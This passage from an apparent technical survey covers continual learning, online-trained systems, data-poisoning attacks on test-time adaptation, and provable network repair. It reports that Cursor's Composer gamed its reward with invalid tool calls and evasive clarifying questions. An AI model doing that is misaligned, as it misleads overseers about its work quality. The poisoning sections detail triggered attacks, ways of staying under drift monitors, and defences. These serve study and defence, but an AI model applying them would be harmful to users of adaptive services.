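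According to the paper's abstract, only methods that keep injecting diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely, but its results are less clear-cut. L2 regularisation, which only shrinks the weights a little at each step, kept improving on the ImageNet sequence for at least 5,000 tasks, although it slowed but did not stop the decline on the shuffled digits. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that shrinking the weights during pretraining made language models better at learning new tasks during later fine-tuning.

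### How general is the loss of plasticity?

Other groups have reproduced the effect, but they disagree about how much it matters outside these benchmarks.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that abrupt task changes exaggerate plasticity loss. They inserted intermediate stages between tasks, either by blending the old and new images or labels or by replacing a growing share of the old examples with new ones. These gradual transitions substantially reduced plasticity loss across four benchmarks. They reason that a small change in the data moves the nearest minimum of the loss function only slightly, so the current weights stay in its basin and gradient descent can follow it. After a large change, the weights may end up in the basin of a poor minimum.

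Dohare and colleagues' experiments only partly conflict with this. Accuracy fell from task to task even when they shuffled the digits' pixels just once per million examples, but each shuffle was an abrupt change. In a separate regression task, they flipped one input bit at a time, and networks got worse with each of six activation functions. That is closer to gradual change, but the learner had only five hidden neurons and was imitating a network with 100, so the result is weak evidence about large networks under slow drift.

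Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, reproduced the decline in ordinary networks and avoided it with a transformer. Over 7,000 shuffled-digit tasks, an ordinary network with about 8 million weights steadily lost accuracy, while a transformer with about 70,000 kept improving. The transformer received the 100 most recent labelled examples as part of its input, which differs from replay that trains on old examples again. Wang and colleagues suspect that it learned a general procedure for using those examples and so had less need to relearn each task in its weights. Access to recent examples wasn't enough by itself, since an ordinary network and a recurrent one given the same examples learned nothing useful in a regression task. The paper didn't compare this approach with continual backpropagation or other remedies.

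Continual backpropagation can undo some of the damage from standard training. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), networks that had lost diversity regained it after switching to this method. But diversity isn't always what limits performance. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that adding continual backpropagation to a standard algorithm for simulated robots generally didn't improve performance, and concluded that stability was the bottleneck in its continually changing environments.

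There is less evidence on large language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly used artificial image tasks and small networks, which reveal little about realistic models. Loss of plasticity is well established for long sequences of tasks that change abruptly, but networks updated online won't necessarily all suffer from it to the same degree.

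### Learning from rewards without a buffer

Often the feedback is a reward rather than a correct answer. For example, a walking robot can measure how far it moved but has no label for the right movement of each joint. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses such rewards to learn which actions work well.

Most deep reinforcement learning stores past experience and trains on batches of it. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) trained three standard algorithms on only the latest experience, using 58 Atari games or 50 simulated control tasks. Typical performance was close to that of random actions, even with the best of 30 settings chosen separately for each task. Two older algorithms designed for this streaming setting also failed when combined with deep networks.

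Their remedy, Stream-X, rescales inputs and rewards using running statistics, normalises the values inside each layer, starts with sparse connections, and limits the size of each update. For a proposed change $u_t$ to a weight $w_t$, the last part computes

$$v_t=\max(\beta v_{t-1},\lvert u_t\rvert),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha\,\frac{u_t}{v_t+\varepsilon},$$

where $\beta$ is slightly less than 1 and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Since $v_t$ is never smaller than $\lvert u_t\rvert$, no weight can move by more than $\alpha$ in one step, however extreme the experience. The price is slower learning after an outlier. If one proposed change is 100 times the usual size and $\beta=0.99$, $v_t$ takes about 460 steps to return to normal.

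With one fixed configuration per algorithm, Stream-X often matched methods that use stored experience. In one test of abrupt change, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a floor whose friction switched between 2.0 and 0.02 every 2 million steps, without warning. The streaming agent recovered after every switch, and whenever a friction level returned, it eventually performed at least as well as it had the previous time. The performance of SAC, a standard algorithm that here stored a million experiences in a buffer, collapsed at the first switch and never recovered.

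Out-of-date experience can explain SAC's initial collapse but not its failure to recover, because new experience would have replaced the old in the buffer by halfway through each period. Smaller buffers didn't restore lasting adaptation. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether the streaming agent's advantage comes from having no buffer, the stabilising techniques, or both. They also can't tell whether the agent remembered how to walk on each floor or relearned it quickly.

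Two demonstrations used real hardware. A four-legged robot learned over 11 hours to turn towards a target direction while people and equipment moved around the laboratory and day turned to night. Its image encoder was frozen, so only the later parts of the network had to adapt. On a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, an agent learned to play the video game Pong from the screen, and its win rate rose from about 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps. This shows that streaming learning is possible on very small devices. But these agents learn partly by trying actions that turn out badly, which is unacceptable in a car among pedestrians.

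### Systems that learn from their users

Recommendation systems suit online training because users supply feedback constantly and one bad recommendation does little harm. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A program matches each user's clicks and likes with the information the model had when it made the recommendation. The program keeps this information on disk because some feedback, such as a purchase, may arrive days later.

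Most of the model is embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent individual users, videos and other items. The system copies recently changed embeddings from the training servers to the live servers every few minutes. It copies the ordinary network weights only once a day, when traffic is low, because they change more slowly. The engineers saw no noticeable loss from combining fresh embeddings with weights up to a day old.

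They measured the value of frequent updates on a week of public advertising data, training on five days and then simulating online training on the other two.

| Update interval | AUC with online training | AUC without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Most of the gain came from updating at all, and halving the interval from an hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points. In a live comparison on one advertising model, the claimed improvement in AUC was far larger, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. The paper doesn't state how old the model without online training was, so it's hard to know how much of this improvement nightly retraining would have achieved.

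The paper describes no quality check before an update goes live. The system saves a daily copy of the training servers to recover from machine failures, not from bad learning.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does check its updates before releasing them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company trains Composer, its coding model, on the reactions of real users. A course by Daily Dose of DS dates the post to March 2026. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, and runs the new model on tests that include Cursor's own benchmark. If the tests show no significant regression, it releases the new version.

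In live comparisons, code edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's project, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without confidence intervals. The short cycle also keeps the training data close to the behaviour of the current model, which makes training more reliable.

In both systems the model influences the data it learns from, since users can only react to what it shows them. Cutler and colleagues extend their bound to this case. The learner then follows an equilibrium, a set of weights that is best for the data those weights produce, though another set might serve users better overall.

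Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. When monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits was falling, Cursor changed the reward.

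## Can an attacker exploit a network that updates itself?

An attacker can exploit a network that updates itself by sending it inputs that change how it processes everyone else's. The network can then misread an image that nobody has altered. This attack is called data poisoning. If the network's weights were fixed, the attacker could only cause errors on inputs that the attacker had altered, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Poisoning a network that adapts without labels requires neither access to the training data nor false labels.

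### Shared statistics and shared weights

An attacker can most quickly affect how the network processes other users' inputs through batch normalisation statistics. Suppose a service processes 200 images at a time, and the 190 from honest users give some neuron values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker supplies the other ten, which each give it a value of 10. The batch mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 2.4, so a value of 1 from an honest user's image becomes 0.2 after normalisation. If the network only recomputes its statistics, this effect ends with the batch.

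Harm done through the weights lasts longer because an update computed from poisoned inputs stays in the network after the attack ends, until later updates or a reset undo it.

Who can carry out such an attack depends on whose inputs the network adapts to. A cloud service that pools requests from strangers is exposed to all of them, while a car that adapts only to its own camera is exposed mainly to people who can place things in front of it, unless it shares weights with other cars. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies shared weights in federated adaptation, where each device adapts to its own inputs and a server averages the updates. An attacker who controls one device can't see the others' data but still influences the weights they all receive.

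### Attacks with inside access

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated such an attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Their attacker knew the network's current weights and could read every other input in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker tried to make the network give a specific wrong label to a specific image without altering that image.

When the attacker controlled ten of the 200 images in a batch (5%), the attack succeeded in more than 92% of trials on ImageNet-C at medium severity, for all six adaptation methods tested. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded only about a quarter of the time with 5% of the batch, and the attacker needed 20% of the batch to succeed more than 80% of the time. The attack generally succeeded most often against the method that only recomputes batch statistics, because those statistics were its target.

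An attacker who controlled 10% of an ImageNet-C batch could also do general damage, raising the error rate on the honest images from 48% to 79%. In these tests the malicious images could look like anything, so a person might have noticed them. When Wu and colleagues limited changes to 8/255 per pixel, which is almost invisible, the attacker needed to control 16% of the batch to be nearly certain of success.

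### Tighter assumptions

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, objected that such results overstate the danger. An outsider can't normally read the live weights of a cloud service or see other customers' images. Repeated trial queries might also trigger an alert, and each one would change the network. Su and colleagues also criticised a different early attack for injecting all its poisoned inputs before adaptation began.

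Their own attacker knew only the network's original weights, which are often public, and its outputs on the attacker's own inputs. For each dataset, the table gives the error rates on benign images under the most damaging attack, out of seven tried on CIFAR-10-C and five on ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
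|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

The unadapted source model had error rates of 43.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 82.1% on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, poisoned Tent was therefore much worse than the source model, while CoTTA and ROID kept most of their advantage over it. On ImageNet-C, all three methods still beat the source model when poisoned.

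The criticism is partly right. A version of the 2023 attack adapted to these rules raised Tent's error only to 26.0%. But hiding the live weights gave little protection, because the attacker could build a stand-in for the live network from its outputs. The strongest attack on Tent did as much damage with this stand-in as with the real weights. Losing access to other users' inputs probably weakened the 2023 attack more than losing access to the weights did.

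The new assumptions also made the attacker's task easier in one respect. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), which follows the same protocol, describes it as giving the attacker half of all inputs. That is ten times the share that was enough for the insider on ImageNet-C. Few outsiders could supply half the traffic of a large service, though one might manage it on a small service or at a quiet hour.

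### Attacks on selected inputs

An attack that ruins accuracy for everyone is likely to be noticed. Nguyen and Nguyen studied an attacker who wants errors only on images that contain a trigger, such as a particular patch in the scene. Their attacker knew the original weights but not the adaptation method, the current weights or anyone else's images. The attack resembles a backdoor, a hidden fault planted during training, except that the network was sound when deployed.

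When the attacker controlled half of each batch, the network assigned 79% to 96% of triggered CIFAR-10-C images to the attacker's chosen class, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. Without the attack, the figure was about 3%. On ImageNet-C, the attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 97%. When the attacker's share varied at random between 10% and 50%, the success rate averaged about 60%. When the share was near 10% in most batches, it averaged about 38%, which would still be a serious failure rate if the trigger were on a road sign.

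The evidence that the attack is hard to detect is mixed. The overall distribution of predicted classes stayed close to normal, so a monitor that only counts predicted classes would probably miss the attack. However, Nguyen and Nguyen also measured how often the network's prediction changed when they slightly altered an image. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack disturbed this rate as much as a version not designed to avoid detection did, so a monitor that tracks this rate might catch it.

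The attack also depends on the attacker's and victim's images sharing a batch. All five adaptation methods in the main tests relied on batch normalisation, so the results provide little evidence about networks without it, such as ViT-B16. Processing each user's images in a separate batch would stop the attacker from affecting the victim through shared statistics, but not through shared weights.

### Practical defences

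Several safeguards developed against error accumulation also resist poisoning. Su and colleagues added them one at a time to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C. They tested two kinds of malicious input, one that leaves the network uncertain and one that it confidently misclassifies.

| Safeguards | Error, uncertain inputs | Error, confidently misclassified inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
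| Skip uncertain inputs | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also require consistent answers on altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also use a moving-average model | 19.8% | 20.2% |

Uncertain inputs do the most damage to an unprotected network because they cause large updates. A filter can remove many of them, but it lets through inputs that the network confidently misclassifies. Randomly restoring some source weights helped when used alone but added nothing when combined with the other three safeguards.

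These are average error rates, and a defence can keep them low while failing on selected inputs. CoTTA's moving average initially cut the triggered attack's success rate to about 13%. Nguyen and Nguyen then made a simple change to the malicious images, without tuning it to this defence, and the rate rose to 41%. Averaging only delays bad updates that all push in the same direction, as it did with ordinary errors.

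Robust statistics, such as the median, limit the influence of extreme inputs. In the example with ten malicious images, the batch mean moved by 0.5, but the median would move by only 0.07. This protection fails once the attacker controls half the values, because they can then push the median to the edge of the honest range. Nguyen and Nguyen found that the triggered attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against a network that used medians. Their attacker controlled half of each batch by default, so this was close to the hardest possible test and doesn't show how medians perform against an attacker who controls 5% of the batch.

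Another option is to mix the batch statistics with those stored from training:

$$\bar\mu=\tau\mu_{\text{train}}+(1-\tau)\mu_{\text{batch}}.$$

The attacker can't change $\mu_{\text{train}}$, so a larger $\tau$ gives more protection. But the network adapts to only a fraction $1-\tau$ of any genuine change. Wu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C accuracy began to fall only when $\tau$ exceeded 0.6. Combining this weighting with stored statistics in the last layers cut attack success by about 50% for ordinary networks, with almost no loss of accuracy. They warn that an attacker with more images could still succeed.

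A fixed reference model, such as the teacher used by Sójka and colleagues, applies the same principle to the weights. They did not test it against an attacker, though, and the student would still be vulnerable if it took its normalisation statistics from a shared batch. Periodic resets have the same weakness, because an attack through these statistics needs only one batch.

### A certified bound for simple learners

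Each of these defences has been tested only against particular attacks, and a new attack may defeat it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead proves a limit on the harm any attacker can do within stated rules. The learner updates its weights after every example, as in the online training described earlier, and each example is poisoned with probability $\epsilon$. The attacker sees all the weights and data so far and may choose any poisoned example $z$ from an allowed set $\mathcal A$, such as all inputs below a certain size.

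The certificate bounds the long-run average of a loss $\ell(\theta)$. If $\theta'$ denotes the weights after the next update, then for any suitable function $\lambda$ of the weights,

$$\text{average loss}\le\sup_{\theta,\;z\in\mathcal A}\Big(\ell(\theta)+\mathbb E[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Big).$$

The proof works because rises and falls in $\lambda$ cancel out over a long run. The average of the bracket is therefore the average loss, which can't exceed the bracket's maximum. Every choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions for the one that gives the lowest bound.

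For example, suppose a learner tracks the mean of a stream with a step size of 0.01. Clean values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker poisons 5% of the values, which can be as large as 10. Without an attack, the average squared error is 0.005. Always sending 10 raises it to 0.28. The best upper bound of the form $\lambda=a\theta^2$ is 0.30, so no attacker can do much better.

With a smaller step size, the estimate takes longer to move but still settles around $0.05\times10=0.5$. A penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero can halve this displacement, but the estimate then follows only half of any genuine change. Bose and colleagues choose settings such as the step size and penalty by weighing ordinary performance against the certificate on similar datasets.

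The paper computes certificates for mean estimation and for linear classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The classifiers separated pairs of image classes or used a language model's frozen features to score the helpfulness of chatbot answers. In the image tests, the losses under three kinds of attack stayed below the certificates. The method could therefore protect a linear last layer on top of a frozen network, but the paper leaves certificates for deep networks to future work.

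The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the loss can be much higher at a particular moment or for a particular user. It assumes that poisoned examples arrive at a constant average rate, and an attacker who floods the system for an hour would violate that assumption.

### Slow attacks and natural drift

A cap on the size of each update reduces the advantage of sending extreme inputs. In the mean-tracking example, a very small cap lowers the displacement from 0.5 to about 0.07, the same as for a median. But a cap also slows the response to real changes, since a network that can move by at most 0.01 per update needs at least 100 updates to follow a shift of 1. A cap alone is also unlikely to be enough, because Iftee and colleagues kept their attacker's updates within ordinary size limits and still report substantial harm to honest devices.

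An attacker can stay under such a limit by changing the network slowly. The CUSUM calculations showed that small changes take longer to detect, and here the operator also wants the network to follow some of them. Suppose dusk can move the correct threshold in the two-class example by 0.001 per batch, so the operator accepts changes of that size. An attacker who moves the network's threshold at the same rate will have shifted it by 1 after 1,000 batches. If the honest inputs haven't changed, the network will misclassify 25% of them. A limit strict enough to stop this attacker would also stop the network from adapting to dusk.

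Comparing the network with its source model would show how far it has moved in total, but dusk also moves it. If the attacker's inputs had exactly the same distribution as inputs at dusk, no test on the unlabelled inputs alone could distinguish the attack from dusk.

Su and colleagues found that confidently misclassified inputs did more harm when their internal features had to resemble those of benign images. Tent's error was 20.2% without this constraint and 54.1% with it. The resemblance helped the attack carry over to other users' images. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test their attack against monitors for unusual features or for drift over time, so it's unclear how slow such an attack would have to be to escape them.

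To separate an attack from natural drift, the operator needs information that the attacker doesn't control. The operator can check who sent the unusual images, because dusk affects every camera in an area, while an attack may come from a few accounts. An attacker with many accounts could hide this difference. The operator can also test the network on a small set of trusted, labelled images from current conditions. This would reveal a general loss of accuracy, but not an attack that affects only images containing a trigger, unless some of the trusted images happened to contain it.

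## Can a faulty network be repaired with a guarantee?

Restoring the source weights undoes the damage from a bad update or an attack, but it doesn't help if the source model itself gives the wrong answer. In that case someone has to find new weights. Let $N_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and let $X$ be the set of inputs to repair. For each input $x$ in $X$, a matrix $A_x$ and a vector $b_x$ describe the acceptable outputs. The repair problem is to find the smallest change $\Delta$ that makes every one of these outputs acceptable:

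$$\min_\Delta\ \lVert\Delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_x\,N_{\theta+\Delta}(x)\le b_x\ \text{ for all }x\in X.$$

For example, the inequalities can express a speed limit or require "pedestrian" to score higher than every other class. In point repair, $X$ is a finite list of inputs, while in region repair it contains whole regions, each with infinitely many inputs.

Retraining on the failures only lowers an average loss, so it may leave some failures in place. Engineers then can't tell whether no repair exists or they chose a poor learning rate. If retraining fixes every input on a finite list, they can confirm this by running the network on each one. The advantage of provable point repair is therefore that it finds the smallest change of a given kind that fixes the whole list, or proves that no such change exists. Region repair gives a stronger guarantee because it covers infinitely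 many inputs, which testing can't do.

### A repair with two parameters

The network $f(x)=w\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+b$ with $w=1$ and $b=0$ gives $f(2)=2$. If $f(2)$ must be at most 1, the repaired parameters must satisfy $2w+b\le1$. The smallest change in total absolute value lowers $w$ to 0.5. Lowering only $b$ would take twice as large a change.

| Repair | $w$ | $b$ | Total change | $f(-1)$ | $f(2)$ | $f(3)$ | $f(4)$ |
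|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Smallest change | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Change only $b$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Smallest change that keeps $f(4)=4$ | 1.5 | −2 | 2.5 | −2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

The smallest repair also changes $f(4)$ from 4 to 2. If 4 was correct, the repair has introduced a new fault. Adding $f(4)=4$ as a constraint prevents this, but it makes the total change five times as large and lowers the output for every negative input from 0 to −2.

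The repair may also fail to carry over to similar inputs. The smallest repair leaves $f(3)$ at 1.5, which is too high if $f(3)$ should also be at most 1. Region repair over all inputs from 2 to 3 would fix this. Since $f$ is a straight line there, checking the two ends is enough, and the smallest such repair sets $w$ to one-third.

### How the linear programme works

Repair is harder in a hidden layer because each weight affects both a neuron's slope and the input at which it switches on. For example, raising $w$ from 1 to 2 in the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx-1)$ doubles its slope and moves the point where it switches on from $x=1$ to $x=0.5$. The output therefore doesn't vary linearly with the weight. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that repairing even one layer exactly is NP-hard, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

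They avoid this by running two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps its old weights and determines which neurons are on. The value copy uses these on-off settings to compute the output, and the repair changes only one layer of its weights. The neuron in the example then gives $wx-1$ when $x>1$ and 0 otherwise, whatever $w$ is. If $J_x$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's weights, the repaired output is exactly

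$$N'(x)=N(x)+J_x\Delta.$$

Every requirement becomes a linear inequality in $\Delta$:

$$A_xJ_x\Delta\le b_x-A_xN(x).$$

Finding the smallest $\Delta$ is now a linear programming problem, which standard software solves in polynomial time. If no $\Delta$ satisfies all the inequalities, that layer can't be repaired this way. Point repair also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, where the value copy uses the tangent line at the activation copy's input.

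Region repair requires a piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU network. Such a network divides its input space into linear regions and computes a single linear function on each. Changing the value weights doesn't move their boundaries. A linear function that meets the requirement at every corner of a region also meets it throughout that region, so the algorithm lists the corners and runs point repair on them.

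The amount of computation grows with the number of corners. A network of $m$ neurons is expected to divide an $n$-dimensional input region into on the order of $m^n$ linear regions. For the 300-neuron aircraft network used in the incremental verification tests, that is about 90,000 for a plane but 2.4 trillion for all five inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur's software handles lines in large networks and planes in medium-sized ones. Wei and Liu's verifier checks a set of images around a camera frame. That set has as many dimensions as the frame has pixel values, which is far too many for this method.

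Separating the two copies can also make the output jump. With $w=2$, the example neuron gives 0 at $x=1$ and almost exactly 1 just above it. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the method is unsuitable for controlling robots, because a tiny change in a sensor reading could cause a sudden change in the command. The paper's claim that the method doesn't work for networks with more than three inputs is too strong, because the limit applies to the dimension of the region, and point repair works with any number of inputs.

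### Provable repair against fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested three kinds of repair. They corrected SqueezeNet, reduced to nine classes, on 752 photographs that modern networks often misclassify. They repaired a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters along 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version. They also repaired an aircraft network with 13,350 parameters on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space that contained violations of a safety rule. The table compares the results with those from fine-tuning all the weights. The ranges cover two learning rates or batch sizes for fine-tuning, and two choices of layer for provable repair of the digit classifier.

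| Task | Method | Time | Accuracy lost elsewhere | Accuracy gained on similar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Provable repair | 8.5 minutes | 5.3 points | Not measured |
| Photographs | Fine-tuning | 82 to 153 minutes | 13.4 to 15.4 points | Not measured |
| Foggy digits | Provable repair | 18 seconds to 11 minutes | 2.4 to 5.9 points | 42.9 to 46.0 points |
| Foggy digits | Fine-tuning | 1.6 to 3.1 seconds | 3.2 to 31.4 points | 37.7 to 60.0 points |
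| Aircraft | Provable repair | 21 seconds | 0 points | 94.7 points |
| Aircraft | Fine-tuning | Stopped after 78 minutes | 11.9 points | 96.0 points |

On the aircraft network, provable repair clearly did better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning never met the requirement on its sample of points and got 650 of 5,466 previously correct answers wrong, while provable repair kept them all correct. But the guarantee covers only the ten planes, which have zero volume in a five-dimensional space, and provable repair left 290 of 5,466 violations found outside those planes uncorrected.

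The SqueezeNet figures make provable repair look somewhat better than it is, because they come from the layer whose repair did the least damage. Finding that layer required trying all ten, which took more than four hours in sequence. One attempt timed out, and the software proved that no repair existed for two other layers.

On foggy digits, fine-tuning with the better learning rate improved accuracy on similar images by at least 14 points more than provable repair did, with a comparable loss on clear ones. This weakens the claim that the smallest change generalises best. However, engineers don't know the better learning rate in advance. With the other one, fine-tuning lost 31.4 points on clear digits, and in a test with 50 lines it ended close to random guessing. Fine-tuning also used only images sampled from each line, so it gave no guarantee for the images between them.

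### Gates, solvers and single-layer repair

Another approach, from *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020), keeps the original network wherever a verifier can prove that it behaves correctly, and corrects it only elsewhere. The verifier splits the input region in the same way as Wei and Liu's. When a region can't be split further, the method takes a counterexample, finds the neuron that contributes most to the violation, and adjusts that neuron's output in a copy of the network. It then verifies the copy over that small region and adjusts it again if necessary.

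In use, a gate checks which region an input belongs to and sends it to the matching copy. All other inputs go to the original network, which confines side effects to the regions that failed. Unlike Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, this one can cover regions of full dimension. Across 587 repair tasks on aircraft networks and small image classifiers, it succeeded in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Repairs took between 2 and 6.5 minutes on average, and the repaired networks agreed with the originals on 97.5% of inputs. However, the method doesn't look for the smallest change, and it accepts any output that the requirement allows. For a rule such as "never advise a turn towards the intruder", it could replace a dangerous answer with one that is permitted but not necessarily good.

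Nobody can write down the exact region that contains all foggy images, so in *PatchNAS*, Fang, Li and colleagues train the gate instead. The gate uses the network's internal features to estimate whether an error is likely, and if so, a small patch network corrects those features. Engineers label a few failures from deployment, and the software uses unlabelled images to choose the patch's design from 200 candidates. The original weights stay frozen, which keeps updates small. But a trained gate can miss a failure or interfere with a correct answer, so the method has no formal guarantee.

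Repair can also be posed as the logic problem of finding weights for which no counterexample exists. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, do this with a general-purpose solver. The repair covers every input in the region and needs neither gates nor a second copy of the network. However, the solver has to search over weights and inputs together, and this nested problem is in a harder complexity class than checking one fixed ReLU network, which is already NP-complete. Their method handles networks of up to a few hundred parameters, with a mild loss of agreement with the original network.

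Majd and colleagues keep the ordinary architecture and change the weights of one layer, but their guarantee covers only a list of inputs. Even a small change in weights can greatly alter behaviour, so they minimise the original training loss as well as the largest weight change. The solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each affected ReLU on each listed input. With their 150 inputs and layers of 32 neurons, repairing the last hidden layer requires 4,800 such variables. They used the method to keep the ankle angles commanded by a prosthesis controller within set limits, and a volunteer walked on the device for ten minutes with repaired controllers. The walk tested the controllers on movements beyond the 150 inputs, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

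In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) repair a network's behaviour on regions specified by their corners, also without a second copy of the network. They report better speed, scalability and generalisation than Sotoudeh and Thakur's method on digit, ImageNet and aircraft networks. The approach is attractive for controllers with few inputs, because a box around a five-dimensional input has only 32 corners. A box around a 784-pixel digit image has $2^{784}$ corners, so image regions still have to be simple shapes such as lines.

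Other methods change a network's behaviour without changing its weights. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) records which neurons are active and how strongly they influence each other on normal and on attacked inputs. It then switches off or adjusts the neurons and connections that best explain the difference. In tests that included ResNet image classifiers and malware detectors, changing a single layer improved accuracy under attack by about 55% on average, and in some cases switching off one neuron improved it by 20%. Such changes are easy to apply and reverse, but the evidence for them is experimental, and a new attack could still succeed.

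### A comparison of 16 methods

The results above come from the developers of each method, who used different datasets and settings. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods under the same conditions. The researchers found 36 published methods but excluded 19 that they couldn't reproduce or adapt. They also mention that some earlier evaluations used test data for the repair itself, which makes a method look better than it is.

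Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network corrected the most errors and improved accuracy the most. Methods that change single layers ranked second for overall accuracy, and methods that change single neurons ranked second for correcting errors. All became less effective as networks grew more complex.

You and colleagues also measured side effects on robustness to small perturbations, on fairness between groups, and on backward compatibility. They define the last as the share of previously correct answers that the repaired network $N'$ gets wrong:

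$$B=P\big(N'(x)\ne y\mid N(x)=y\big).$$

This matters because people learn where a system is reliable. An update can raise a diagnostic model's average accuracy but make it wrong on cases where a doctor has learned to trust it, and the doctor may not notice. No method achieved the best repair while also raising accuracy and without harming the other properties.

The comparison is weaker evidence about provable repair than about repair in general. The methods it left out include Sotoudeh and Thakur's and its successor by Tao and colleagues. You and colleagues included two single-layer methods, but one relies on a verification tool so slow that they repaired only one part of each network with it. They also scored methods on ordinary accuracy, whereas provable repair aims to satisfy a requirement without exception. The results best support trying retraining first when an engineer mainly wants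 fewer errors.

### Repairs on larger networks

Transformers, now standard for text and widely used for images, have far more weights than the networks in most of these tests. The method in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees that every image in a repair set is classified correctly, without changing the architecture. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes that method as fine-tuning followed by a constraint solver on the final layer, and reports that it doesn't transfer well to text because the solver destroys what the network learned about similar inputs during fine-tuning.

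WARP instead changes the second-to-last layer, which has 768 by 768 weights in the paper's models. It uses a linear approximation of how weight changes affect the network, solves a quadratic programme for the smallest change that corrects all the listed failures, and repeats from the new weights. It stops only when the real network, not the approximation, classifies every listed failure correctly by a set margin. This took four to six rounds. Further constraints protect a second list of examples that the model already gets right. If the process doesn't converge, there is no guarantee.

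Hsu and colleagues tested WARP on DistilBERT and the larger BERT, using texts that attackers had altered to cause errors. The two tasks were judging whether a review is positive and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each case had between 47 and 108 listed failures, and WARP and fine-tuning of the whole model each corrected all of them.

| Task and model | Ordinary text: original | WARP | Fine-tuning | New attacks: original | WARP | Fine-tuning |
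|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 98.2% | 91.4% | 93.6% | 22.3% | 69.0% | 50.2% |
| Reviews, BERT | 98.5% | 92.7% | 93.8% | 23.2% | 64.7% | 56.7% |
| Inference, DistilBERT | 99.2% | 83.8% | 80.8% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 36.3% |
| Inference, BERT | 99.0% | 86.2% | 87.4% | 39.3% | 47.9% | 40.1% |

WARP did better than fine-tuning on new attacks in all four cases, by 8 to 19 points. On the inference task, however, it was still right less than half the time, with only two possible answers. The model had classified all the ordinary texts correctly just before the repair, and WARP made it misclassify between 7% and 16% of them. It still classified all of the 200 to 800 examples on WARP's protected list correctly. Without that list, accuracy on ordinary text fell almost to zero. Protecting a few hundred examples evidently helps a great deal but doesn't preserve the rest of the model's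 behaviour.

The size of the repaired layer may not explain WARP's success, because each round restricts the change to a subspace with $2\times768=1{,}536$ free numbers by the method's own formula, as many as the weights in the two-class final layer. WARP also certifies a distance within which each repaired answer can't change, but this distance applies to the numbers entering the repaired layer, so it doesn't show which changes of wording are safe.

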